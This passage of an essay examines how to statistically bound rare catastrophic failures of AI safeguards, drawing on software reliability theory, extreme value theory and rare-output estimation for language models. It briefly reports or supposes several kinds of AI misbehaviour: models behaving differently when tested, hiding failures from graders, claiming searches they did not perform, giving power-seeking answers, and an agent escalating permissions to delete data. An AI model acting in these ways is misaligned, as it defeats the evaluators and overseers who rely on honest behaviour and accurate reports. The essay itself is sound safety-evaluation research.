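Suppose a safeguard fails with probability $p$ in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability of no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. If this is 5% or less, a tester who sees no failures can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below $p$. The number of trials required is

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

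Statisticians call this the rule of three. It means that a safeguard with a failure probability of $p$ or higher would pass the test at most 5% of the time, not that a safeguard that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough.

Testing for fairly common failures takes a manageable number of observations. *Remarks on the statistical aspects of the safety analysis* (2013) describes a method in which analysts simulate a device 59 times, which gives 95% confidence that the worst result is at least as bad as 95% of all possible results (the rule of three gives 60 simulations). Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 harmful prompts are enough to test for a harm rate of 1%. AdvBench, a public set of 520 such prompts, is more than large enough. The required number grows quickly for the smaller failure probabilities that matter for catastrophes.

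| Largest acceptable failure probability | Failure-free record needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 per prompt | 299 prompts |
| 2.7 in a million per attempt by a skilled attacker | 1.1 million attempts |
| 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per interaction | 11 billion interactions |
| 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 per year | 30,000 years |

The second and third rows are the earlier illustrative budgets for a model that people use a billion times a day, and the fourth is the aviation target. The number of trials depends mostly on how small $p$ is. Raising the confidence to 99% increases it relatively little, to about 4.6/$p$. A failure during the test also has a moderate effect, since 95% confidence takes 4.7/$p$ trials with one failure and 6.3/$p$ with two.

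Making each trial realistic is much harder than running many trials, so volume may not be the main obstacle for AI. If an automated trial cost a tenth of a cent, 11 billion would cost $11 million, which a leading developer could afford. But if each of the 1.1 million attempts in the second row took a human expert six hours, the test would take about 3,300 years of full-time work.

The trials also have to be independent. A tester who rewords 1,000 prompts a thousand times each has a million prompts, but if the rewordings always get the same result as the original, they support a bound of only 3 in 1,000. Kaur points out the worse possibility that a model recognises it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole test. More trials would then mostly give more information about that strategy.

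### What software engineers found

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem in the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for an average of about 1.1 million years before its first failure. With ten thousand copies running in parallel, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and they thought testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

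They also considered reliability growth models, which fit a trend to a program's failure rate as programmers remove its bugs. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. The same calculation for five other programs gave between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

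Using several programs as backups for each other doesn't avoid the problem. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they share a weakness, they might fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would then have only about an 8% chance of revealing even one joint failure, so engineers would probably conclude that the system was a thousand times safer than it is. Testers face the same problem when they have to show that layered safeguards around an AI model almost never fail together.

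Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can process them quickly in testing. If such a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, 1.3 years of testing would be enough. This is encouraging for AI because very dangerous requests are rare and a developer can test many copies of a model at once. But the developer still needs realistic dangerous requests and a reliable way to tell whether each response is a failure.

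Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what somebody with no prior idea of the failure rate should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. The probability of surviving another $t$ hours is then

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for another thousand without failure. To give it an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, an observer would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure.

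A developer's good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that the next one will be safe. An observer who has seen $n$ successes in $n$ attempts, and had no prior idea of the success rate, should give the next attempt a $(n+1)/(n+2)$ probability of success. If a company has released ten AI models without a catastrophe, the probability that the next release also avoids one is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of catastrophe. Almost everybody would consider 8% too high for past models, but they would base that judgment on knowledge of what the models could do, and the record of ten releases adds little to that knowledge.

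Littlewood and Strigini also object to using stress-strength interference for software at all. Engineers can make a bridge safer by overbuilding it because the danger rises with the load. Software usually fails because of a particular combination of events, with no identifiable stress that was too high. This seems right for most accidents involving AI models, although an attacker's effort is at least partly a stress in the engineer's sense.

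Twenty years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought their basic message still held. Cheaper computers allowed much longer simulated tests, but that made other doubts more important, such as whether the test program could recognise a failure. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. If the evidence falls short of the target, society can accept limited confidence that the system meets it, set a less strict target, or not use the system.

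### Getting more from each trial

Since large numbers of trials are expensive, testers have looked for ways to learn more from each one. Kaur gives the example of an attack campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. With a fixed set of prompts, the same increase would take about 4,400 clean answers, if "unsafe" meant a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 and "safe" meant half that. But the campaign's two success rates are hard to establish. A developer could try it on models trained to be unsafe, but those models might fail in different ways from one that is unsafe by accident.

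Testers can also divide a dangerous task into stages. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with four stages. Testers start an AI agent ten times at the beginning of each stage, and it fails every time. These 40 trials show with 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most about a 6 in 100,000 chance of completing all four stages in a row. Testing the whole task directly would take about 61,000 trials to establish the same limit.

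The number of attempts that can safely be allowed depends on what happens after a failure. If the acceptable chance of the agent ever completing the task is 1%, the 40 trials are enough to allow 169 attempts at individual stages when every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 when it keeps its progress. Both figures assume that the agent can't skip a stage and never does better in real use than it did in the tests. The trials don't test either assumption.

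### What prior confidence adds

People usually have some reason to trust a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that reason with the test results. This normally requires them to state how likely they consider every possible failure probability, which few experts can do. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs that an expert can defend, and uses the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with them.

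*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 5 in 10,000 demands. The worst case consistent with this belief is a 99% chance that the system fails on exactly 5 in 10,000 demands and a 1% chance that it always fails, so the expert has to assume an average failure probability of about 1.05%. After only 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case average falls to 0.057%, because a system that always failed would have failed on the first demand.

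No amount of further testing brings the worst case below 5 in 10,000 unless the expert also thinks the system might be perfect. A small, carefully checked program for shutting down a reactor might contain no faults. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects the assumption that self-driving cars might be perfect, because they rely on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. The same reasoning surely applies to frontier AI models.

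Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to self-driving cars. Let $\theta$ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the failure probability per mile is at most $\varepsilon$, and let $p$ be the higher value that the assessor needs to rule out. After $n$ miles without a failure, the lowest justified confidence that the true value is no more than $p$ is

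$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is a tenth of $p$, an assessor who starts with 50% confidence needs about 3.3/$p$ miles to reach 95%, slightly more than the rule of three requires. Starting with 80% confidence reduces this to 1.7/$p$, and starting with 90% reduces it to 0.83/$p$. For a target of one death in 10 billion miles, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 8.3 billion miles, compared with 30 billion under the rule of three. But Waymo's cars had driven little more than 20 million miles on public roads when Zhao and colleagues wrote. They conclude that prior knowledge can help a lot, but that some targets will remain too strict to verify.

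For a frontier model, the conclusion might depend almost entirely on the prior belief. Suppose an expert is 99% confident that a model's safeguards meet the budget of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per interaction. After 14 million interactions without a failure, the worst-case average failure probability would be only about twice the budget. Without the expert's belief, the same record would support a bound of about 2 in 10 million, 800 times the budget. The strength of the argument therefore depends on the expert's reasons for being 99% confident. Engineers can get such confidence from checking a simple backup system or from the records of many similar systems. Nobody has comparable evidence about the worst failures of frontier models.

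Developers could also expand a release in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes this approach for self-driving cars, where a small early fleet limits the risk and its safe operation justifies a larger one. It also describes work that counts evidence from before an update, on the assumption that the update made the car safer. That assumption is risky for AI because a new model's greater capabilities may make it more dangerous.

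### When real use can supply the sample

OpenAI has tried using real conversations to predict how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an existing model, had the new model write the next response, and counted the failures. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, and their predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates observed after release.

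The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to have searched 35 times per 100,000 conversations, instead of the predicted 1.7. Williams and colleagues blame their largest errors mainly on differences between the simulation and real use, which a larger sample wouldn't fix. They also note that a sample of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%.

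After release, the sample can be much larger. A model used a billion times a day has 11 billion interactions in 11 days, enough to test the budget of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the safeguards failed at exactly that rate, about three failures would occur. The budget assumes that one failure in a million leads to catastrophe, so collecting this sample would carry about a 3 in a million chance of a catastrophe.

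Even so, the developer would have to recognise the three failures. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one harmless interaction in 10,000 would produce 1.1 million false alarms. Missing a fifth of real failures would matter less, because the developer could compensate with 25% more interactions. But if a model learned to hide a particular kind of failure from the grader, the developer would not find it with any number of interactions.

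The developer must also decide in advance when to stop testing. Suppose a safeguard is exactly at the acceptable limit, so it has a 5% chance of passing each test. If the developer makes a trivial change and retests after each failure, the safeguard is more likely than not to pass within 14 tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a method that lets a developer check the results after every trial and stop at any time without losing the statistical guarantee.

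Their method also accounts for failures that nobody has thought of, by putting an upper limit on the probability that the next trial will reveal a new kind of failure. A biologist might similarly estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to an undiscovered species. In an experiment with records of AI coding agents, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to show that this probability was below 10%. The method can't determine how bad the undiscovered failures would be. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of sampling can establish an upper limit on the expected harm if an extremely unlikely event could do unlimited damage.

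Billions of real interactions can serve as the sample when each failure does little harm and can be recognised, and when the model and its users stay roughly the same. An unrepeatable catastrophe meets none of these conditions well. Confirming a target of 1 in 10,000 per year would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe, and developers replace their models within months. Counting interactions instead of years doesn't shorten the test, because the acceptable probability per interaction shrinks in proportion. Most interactions are also harmless, so even 11 billion of them provide very little evidence about what would happen if an expert tried to build a weapon. Every developer has a clean record until its first catastrophe, so a clean record alone doesn't show that the risk is low.

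### Three curves that fit the same data

Engineers rarely count failures for important structures, since they can't afford to let many collapse, so they rely on fitted curves instead.

Suppose a part has a strength of exactly 50, and the stress on it has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6. An engineer considers three stress distributions with that mean and standard deviation: a normal, a lognormal, and a Student t with three degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal curve but has much more of its probability in the tails.

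| Distribution of stress | Failure probability | Expected number of values above 35 in 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 in 10 million | 0.6 |
| Lognormal | 5 in 10,000 | 2.0 |
| Student t | 1.6 in 1,000 | 1.1 |

The curves' failure probabilities differ by a factor of more than 5,000, but the largest observations provide little evidence for choosing between them. For example, the probability that exactly one of a hundred values is above 35 is 34% under the normal curve, 27% under the lognormal and 37% under the Student t.

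A statistician could also use the other 99 values, and would often notice that a lognormal sample is lopsided. But ruling out one curve doesn't show that another is right all the way to 50. Suppose the stress follows a normal curve 999 times in 1,000, but something unusual pushes it to 60 the other time. A sample of 100 would miss this 90% of the time. The engineer would then calculate a failure probability of 3 in 10 million, when the true figure is 1 in 1,000. To confirm the lower figure by counting, the engineer would need about 10 million observations without a failure.

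Physical theory sometimes justifies a particular curve. For instance, a brittle part tends to break at its weakest point, which gives engineers a reason to expect a certain distribution of strength. There is no such theory for how long attackers will keep trying to get past an AI model's safeguards.

In the earlier misuse example, the time attackers are willing to spend followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 100 hours. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives almost the same share of attackers who would spend at least 400 hours, 1.9% instead of 1.8%. But the share is 0.3% instead of 0.09% at 700 hours, and 3 in 100,000 instead of 2 in a billion at 2,000 hours, a difference of more than 10,000-fold. A developer whose safeguards take 2,000 hours to break would want to know which distribution is right, but could hardly tell from a survey of a few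 hundred attackers.

### Estimating the parameters

Even if the engineer knows that the stress is normally distributed, they must still estimate its mean and standard deviation from data. Suppose that 20 observations have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6. The 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation is then 4.6 to 8.8. If the true mean is 20, the failure probability is about 2 in 100 billion when the true standard deviation is 4.6, and about 3 in 10,000 when it is 8.8.

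A Bayesian calculation can average over this uncertainty to get a single predictive probability, the probability that the next stress exceeds the strength given the data so far. With no strong prior beliefs about the mean and standard deviation, the result is

$$P\left(T_{n-1} > \frac{50-\bar{x}}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right)$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the $n$ observations, and $T_{n-1}$ follows a Student t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For 20 observations, this is about 5 in 100,000. An engineer who treated the estimates as exact would get 3 in 10 million, which is about 180 times lower.

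With 100 observations, the predictive probability falls to 1.4 in a million, only about five times the figure for known parameters. But this calculation assumes a normal distribution, so it can't correct for the much larger errors that come from choosing the wrong distribution.

### Extreme value theory

Statisticians have a more principled way to extend a curve beyond the data. Extreme value theory concerns the largest of many independent observations from the same distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles down as the number of observations grows, it must approach one of three types. A shape parameter, ξ, distinguishes them:

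- The Gumbel type has ξ equal to 0. Normal, lognormal and exponential distributions all lead to it.
- The Fréchet type has a positive ξ and a much heavier tail. The Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom leads to it, with ξ equal to 1/3. (If ξ is 1 or more, the average is infinite.)
- The Weibull type has a negative ξ and a maximum that no observation can exceed.

A related result lets analysts use every observation above some high threshold $u$, instead of only the largest. For a sufficiently high threshold, the amounts by which observations exceed it approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The probability of exceeding a still higher level $x$ is then

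$$P(X > x) \approx P(X > u)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ describes how spread out the exceedances are. When ξ is 0, the last factor becomes $e^{-(x-u)/\sigma}$.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 stress measurements exceed 30, $\sigma$ is 3, and the part again has a strength of 50. The failure probability then depends heavily on $\xi$.

| Shape parameter ξ | Probability that stress exceeds 50 |
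|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 (stress can't exceed 45) |
| −0.1 | 8 in 10 million |
| 0 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 0.2 | 7 in 10,000 |

With 50 exceedances, the standard error of ξ is about 0.14 if its true value is 0, so the data could hardly exclude any row of this table. The analyst could lower the threshold to get more exceedances, but the formula is less accurate there. *Estimating failure probabilities* (2011) describes a similar trade-off in a method for cases with at most a few observed failures. The method enlarges the set of outcomes that count as failure until it contains enough observations, then scales the estimate back down. A larger set provides more data but can include outcomes that may behave differently from real failures.

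Knowing the type isn't enough either, because normal and lognormal distributions both have a ξ of 0 but gave failure probabilities that differed by a factor of almost 2,000 in the example above. The theory describes thresholds far out in the tail, and a real sample may not reach that far. It also assumes that whatever produces the moderately large values produces the very large ones too. This may be reasonable for floods on one river, but it wouldn't hold for the rare jump to a stress of 60, or for an attacker who discovers a new method. Researchers have nonetheless applied extreme value theory to the outputs of language models, where they can collect far more data.

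### Choosing a curve is a decision

Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979), in *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, argue that engineers shouldn't expect to choose a distribution from data and physical knowledge alone. They think the choice is arbitrary when it is based only on which curve fits best, and that this problem is worst when data is scarce and the required reliability is high. They recommend using decision theory, which takes the consequences of a wrong choice into account.

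In the example with three curves, an engineer who assumes that stress is normally distributed would accept a strength of 50, which gives a failure probability of 3 in 10 million. If the stress is really lognormal, the part would need a strength of 83 to have the same failure probability. Wrongly assuming the lognormal wastes material, while wrongly assuming the normal makes failure almost 2,000 times more likely than the engineer thinks. The second risk might be sensible to take for a garden shed, but not for a dam above a town.

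An engineer who is fairly sure that stress follows a normal curve can still have good reason to build a stronger part. If there is a 99% chance that the stress is normal and a 1% chance that it is lognormal, the overall failure probability at a strength of 50 is about 6 in a million. That is 20 times the probability under the normal curve alone, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the stress is lognormal.

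Grigoriu and colleagues found that the best choice of distribution tends to be conservative when data is limited and becomes less so as more data arrives. This gives supporters of safety margins a principled reason to want larger ones when less is known. An AI developer could likewise assume a heavy-tailed distribution for attackers' persistence until it had enough data to justify a lighter tail. The resulting failure probability would be nominal, like those in building codes, because it would partly reflect how bad the developer thought a mistake would be.

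## Whether rare model outputs can be estimated without observing them

Counting failures takes about 3/$p$ trials, and fitting a curve requires a guess about its tail. Researchers have other options with a language model, because they can inspect and alter it in ways they can't with a bridge. Some have used about 1,100 samples to estimate probabilities as accurately as counting would with more than 90 million. Such methods are the strongest technical reply to the argument that measuring rare failures takes impossibly many trials, but so far they work best for events much simpler than a catastrophe.

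### Why a language model is easier to study than a bridge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a program picks one at random according to those probabilities. The probability of a whole output $y$ of $L$ tokens in response to a query $x$ is therefore a product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} p(y_\ell \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})$$

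Researchers can calculate the probability of a specific output, even if the model has never produced it, by feeding the output to the model and multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If each of ten tokens has a 10% chance of following the ones before it, the output has a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Engineers can't read a bridge's probability of collapse directly from the bridge in this way. Researchers can also run the same model from the same starting point millions of times without wearing it out, and they can alter a copy of it so that a rare failure becomes common.

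A failure usually covers a huge number of outputs, since a model could word the same dangerous instructions in many ways. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token outputs. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all the harmful outputs, so researchers have to estimate the total from a sample.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton started this line of work in 2024 with *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random inputs to small models and estimated how often a particular token would be the model's top choice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, describe how Wu and Hilton's methods fail. One method searches for inputs that trigger the token, but it often finds none for the rarest tokens and so gives an estimate of zero. Another method, which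 uses the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), avoids zeros but tends to overestimate.

### Extrapolating from the worst queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the elicitation probability of a query, which is the probability that the model's response to it shows a particular behaviour. Even a query that the model almost always refuses can have a small one. Much of the risk in a large deployment often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they try to predict how high these will be:

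1. They collect a sample of queries and measure the elicitation probability $p$ of each.
2. They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises as $p$ rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to a fraction of $1/n$, which gives a prediction for the worst of $n$ queries: $\log(1/n) = a\psi + b$.

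Extreme value theory justifies the straight line if the highest scores approximately follow a Gumbel distribution. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. On a straight line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, so the highest probability would be about 10⁻²·⁶⁷ among 10,000 queries and 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ among 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then produce the behaviour about one time in 60, even though the worst query in the original sample of 1,000 was likely to do so only about once in 10,000 attempts.

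Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one harmful sentence, because that takes a single pass through the model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

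The forecasts were much more accurate when Jones and colleagues sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of information. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, or about 1.5-fold. These were also easier cases, since 100 to 500 responses per query were enough to measure the elicitation probabilities. The method also predicted how often some system prompts would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions, though these answers may not reflect how it would act in a real task.

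Such a forecast can be badly wrong if it assumes the wrong type of tail. Jones and colleagues also tried fitting a normal curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The normal curve underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. For predictions of the fraction of queries that would exceed a given elicitation probability, the normal curve was off by 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude, and the line by about 0.8.

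A developer can partly check for this by fitting the line to 100 queries and testing how well it predicts the worst of 10,000 before extending it further. But a line that stays straight through 90,000 queries could still bend before a billion, for example if one query in 10 million uses a trick that works every time. Jones and colleagues also assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries after release, which won't hold if attackers adapt.

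### Reweighting samples from an altered model

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a failure for a particular query. A researcher alters a copy of the model so that the failure becomes common, and samples from this copy, which statisticians call the proposal. Each failure then gets a weight, equal to its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the proposal. With $N$ samples $y_1, \dots, y_N$, the estimated failure probability is

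$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,\Phi(y_i)$$

where $p$ is the original model, $q$ is the proposal, and $\Phi$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else.

Suppose a model can fail in only two ways, output A and output B, with a total probability of 1 in 100,000.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability in the original model | 1 in a million | 9 in a million |
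| Probability in a good proposal | 5% | 45% |
| Weight with the good proposal | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Probability in a bad proposal | 50% | 1 in a million |
| Weight with the bad proposal | 0.000002 | 9 |

With the good proposal, about 50 of 100 samples are failures. The estimate is 50 × 0.00002 / 100, or 1 in 100,000, which is correct. The typical error is about 10%. Direct sampling would need 10 million samples to get the same error.

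The bad proposal also produces about 50 failures in 100 samples, but nearly always output A. The estimate is 50 × 0.000002 / 100, or 1 in a million, a tenth of the true value. The error can't be detected from the sample, because the weights are all equal, as they are with the good proposal. About once in 10,000 runs, output B appears, and its weight of 9 raises the estimate to 9%, which is 9,000 times too high. The estimates average out to the true value over endless repetitions, but almost every run is too low. Getting the typical error down to 10% would take about 81 million samples, eight times as many as direct sampling.

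#### Steering a model's activations

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used importance sampling to estimate how often each of five small, openly available models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, would respond harmfully to 313 harmful requests. They sampled from versions of the same models with shifted activations, which made harmful responses more common. To keep the importance weights under control, they could blend the altered model's probabilities with the original's or switch back to the original partway through a response.

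Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to only 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but 74% of the requests got at least one harmful response when 10,000 responses to each were sampled at random. Importance sampling matched the estimates from 10,000 direct samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, and it reduced the number of samples needed most when these were rare.

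These checks can't test estimates much below 1 in 10,000, because they rely on 10,000 direct samples. They also leave out every request for which direct sampling found no harmful response, which was 82% of the requests for one of the models, Olmo-3-7B. Yet one of the estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, and confirming that by counting would take about 600 billion samples without a failure.

#### Training the proposal

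Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, got around this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could calculate accurately in another way. In most of their tests, the event was simply that a particular token $v$ appeared somewhere in the output. They ran the original model normally and, at every step before the token appeared, recorded the probability that it would come next. The average total equals the probability that the token ever appears:

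$$\mu = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_1, \dots, y_{\ell-1})\,\mathbf{1}\{v \text{ has not yet appeared}\}\right]$$

Every run contributes to this average even if the token never appears. The reference values go down to about 1 in a billion, with standard errors of around 1% for the rarest events. This shortcut isn't available for most failures, so Yang and colleagues used it only to check their general method, which trains a proposal in small steps:

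1. The altered copy generates 128 outputs.
2. Training adjusts the copy to raise a surrogate, a quantity that tends to increase as the event becomes more likely. For a target token, it is the average log-probability of that token at each step.
3. A penalty keeps the copy's next-token probabilities close to the original model's. The penalty grows if the importance weights become too uneven.
4. After 300 rounds, the copy generates fresh outputs and the researchers reweight them.

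Tests of this method covered 319 events with GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. For 50-token outputs from GPT-2 and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, the method needed about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Direct sampling would need about 92 million. Training the proposal takes much more computing than drawing the samples, but even with training included, the method used about 1/950 as much computing as direct sampling would. Gemma-2 needed about 1,400 samples for 10-token outputs, compared with 135 million for direct sampling.

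The savings were much smaller for more complicated events. For events that required three tokens to appear in any order, the largest saving was 196-fold in samples and 11-fold in total computing. For the most common of these events, with a probability of 0.7%, training a proposal took almost 150 times as much computing as sampling directly. This drawback is minor because direct sampling works well enough for an event that common.

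A harmful action by an AI agent would need a different surrogate. Yang and colleagues imagine an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. A researcher could train the proposal to issue delete commands more often, because every such failure includes one. Many samples would be harmless attempts without the right permissions, but they would only waste some computing. A surrogate that favours one way of deleting data is more dangerous, because the proposal may then almost never produce the others, like the bad proposal in the example. Yang and colleagues warn that the samples can have similar weights even when the proposal misses some routes to the failure.

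Training several proposals with different surrogates could help reveal missed routes. If their estimates differed widely, at least one proposal would have missed a route, but similar estimates would not rule out that they had all missed the same one.

#### Tilting without training

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a method that works without a separate model. They choose a score $\phi(y)$, such as how hard a text is to read, and sample outputs with probability proportional to $p(y)\,e^{-\lambda\phi(y)}$. A negative $\lambda$ favours high scores and a positive one favours low scores. To do this, they cut a text at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version by a rule that produces the right probabilities in the long run. They then combine and reweight samples from several values of $\lambda$.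 They demonstrated the method on TinyStories-8M, a tiny model that writes children's stories.

Yang and colleagues tried this approach on their own events, using slightly more compute than their method needs for a 128-sample estimate. The approach was accurate for moderately common events but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000. If a rare output looks nothing like the common ones, a series of small changes may never reach it. Finding no examples is at least an obvious failure, unlike a confident estimate that misses 90% of the probability.

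### Splitting a rare event into common steps

Splitting replaces one very unlikely event with a series of fairly likely ones. A researcher chooses a score $S$ that measures how close a sample is to the failure, and a series of levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K$, where reaching $L_K$ means failure. With $L_0 = -\infty$,

$$P(S \ge L_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(S \ge L_k \mid S \ge L_{k-1})$$

At each level, the researcher discards the samples that fall short, copies the rest, and then has to change the copies slightly so that they don't all stay identical. If half of the samples that reach each level also reach the next, the probability of passing 30 levels is about 1 in a billion, and a few hundred samples per level are enough to estimate the fraction that passes reasonably well.

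Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to a model's activations because it is easier to make small changes to numbers than to words. They use Wu and Hilton's test, in which the rare event is that a given token is the model's top choice for a random input. The score is how far that token is ahead of or behind the strongest alternative. The models have only one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. The reference values come from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that sample, so its reference value could easily be wrong by half.

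Splitting was less biased than the earlier activation method, although its errors varied more from token to token. Splitting did better or about as well when underestimates and overestimates counted equally, but the earlier method did better when underestimates counted much more, because it tends to overestimate. A developer deciding whether to release a model might reasonably prefer the earlier method for that reason.

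This method also depends on guessing the tail correctly. It samples activations from a curve fitted to real ones, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. It can also reach combinations of activations that no actual text would produce. They therefore treat its results as diagnostic evidence, not as a guaranteed limit on the risk.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses the original model throughout and only changes how many samples go to each partly written response. Suppose that 100 stories are half finished, each with a weight of 1%, and that two of them seem to be turning toxic. The researcher could continue 25 copies of each of these two, with a weight of 0.04% per copy, and 50 of the other 98 stories, with a weight of 1.96% each. The total weight is still 100%. If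 five of the copies end up toxic and none of the other stories do, the estimated probability of a toxic story is 0.2%.

The estimates are right on average no matter how the researcher decides which stories look promising, but a bad choice wastes samples. Liu and colleagues tested this with TinyStories-33M and a story opening that leads to a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. Using a toxicity score alone made the method less efficient than direct sampling, probably because unfinished stories contain too little information. The best versions, which grouped stories by the model's activations early on and by the toxicity score later, were about twice as efficient as direct sampling.

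With this approach, the average of 40 runs came within 1% of the reference value, but both figures are too uncertain for that agreement to show 1% accuracy. Individual runs had a standard deviation larger than the probability they were estimating. The reference value came from about a million direct samples, which at that probability means only 13 toxic stories, so its standard error is about 28%.

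Liu and colleagues also ran the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples. In three categories of harmful request, its average estimates were 14% to 26% away from the reference values, closer than those from Angell and colleagues' method. But these failures had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. In the two categories where failures were more common, the estimates varied about as much from run to run as direct sampling would with the same number of samples.

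### The wrong queries and the wrong judge

An accurate estimate for one request can be very wrong for similar ones. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target model. For one request to Phi-4, the original wording had an estimated 5 in a trillion chance of a harmful response, while the worst rewording had a chance of 1.5 in 1,000. Even if the other wordings never led to a harmful response, the average chance over all 26 would be more than 10 million times the estimate for the original.

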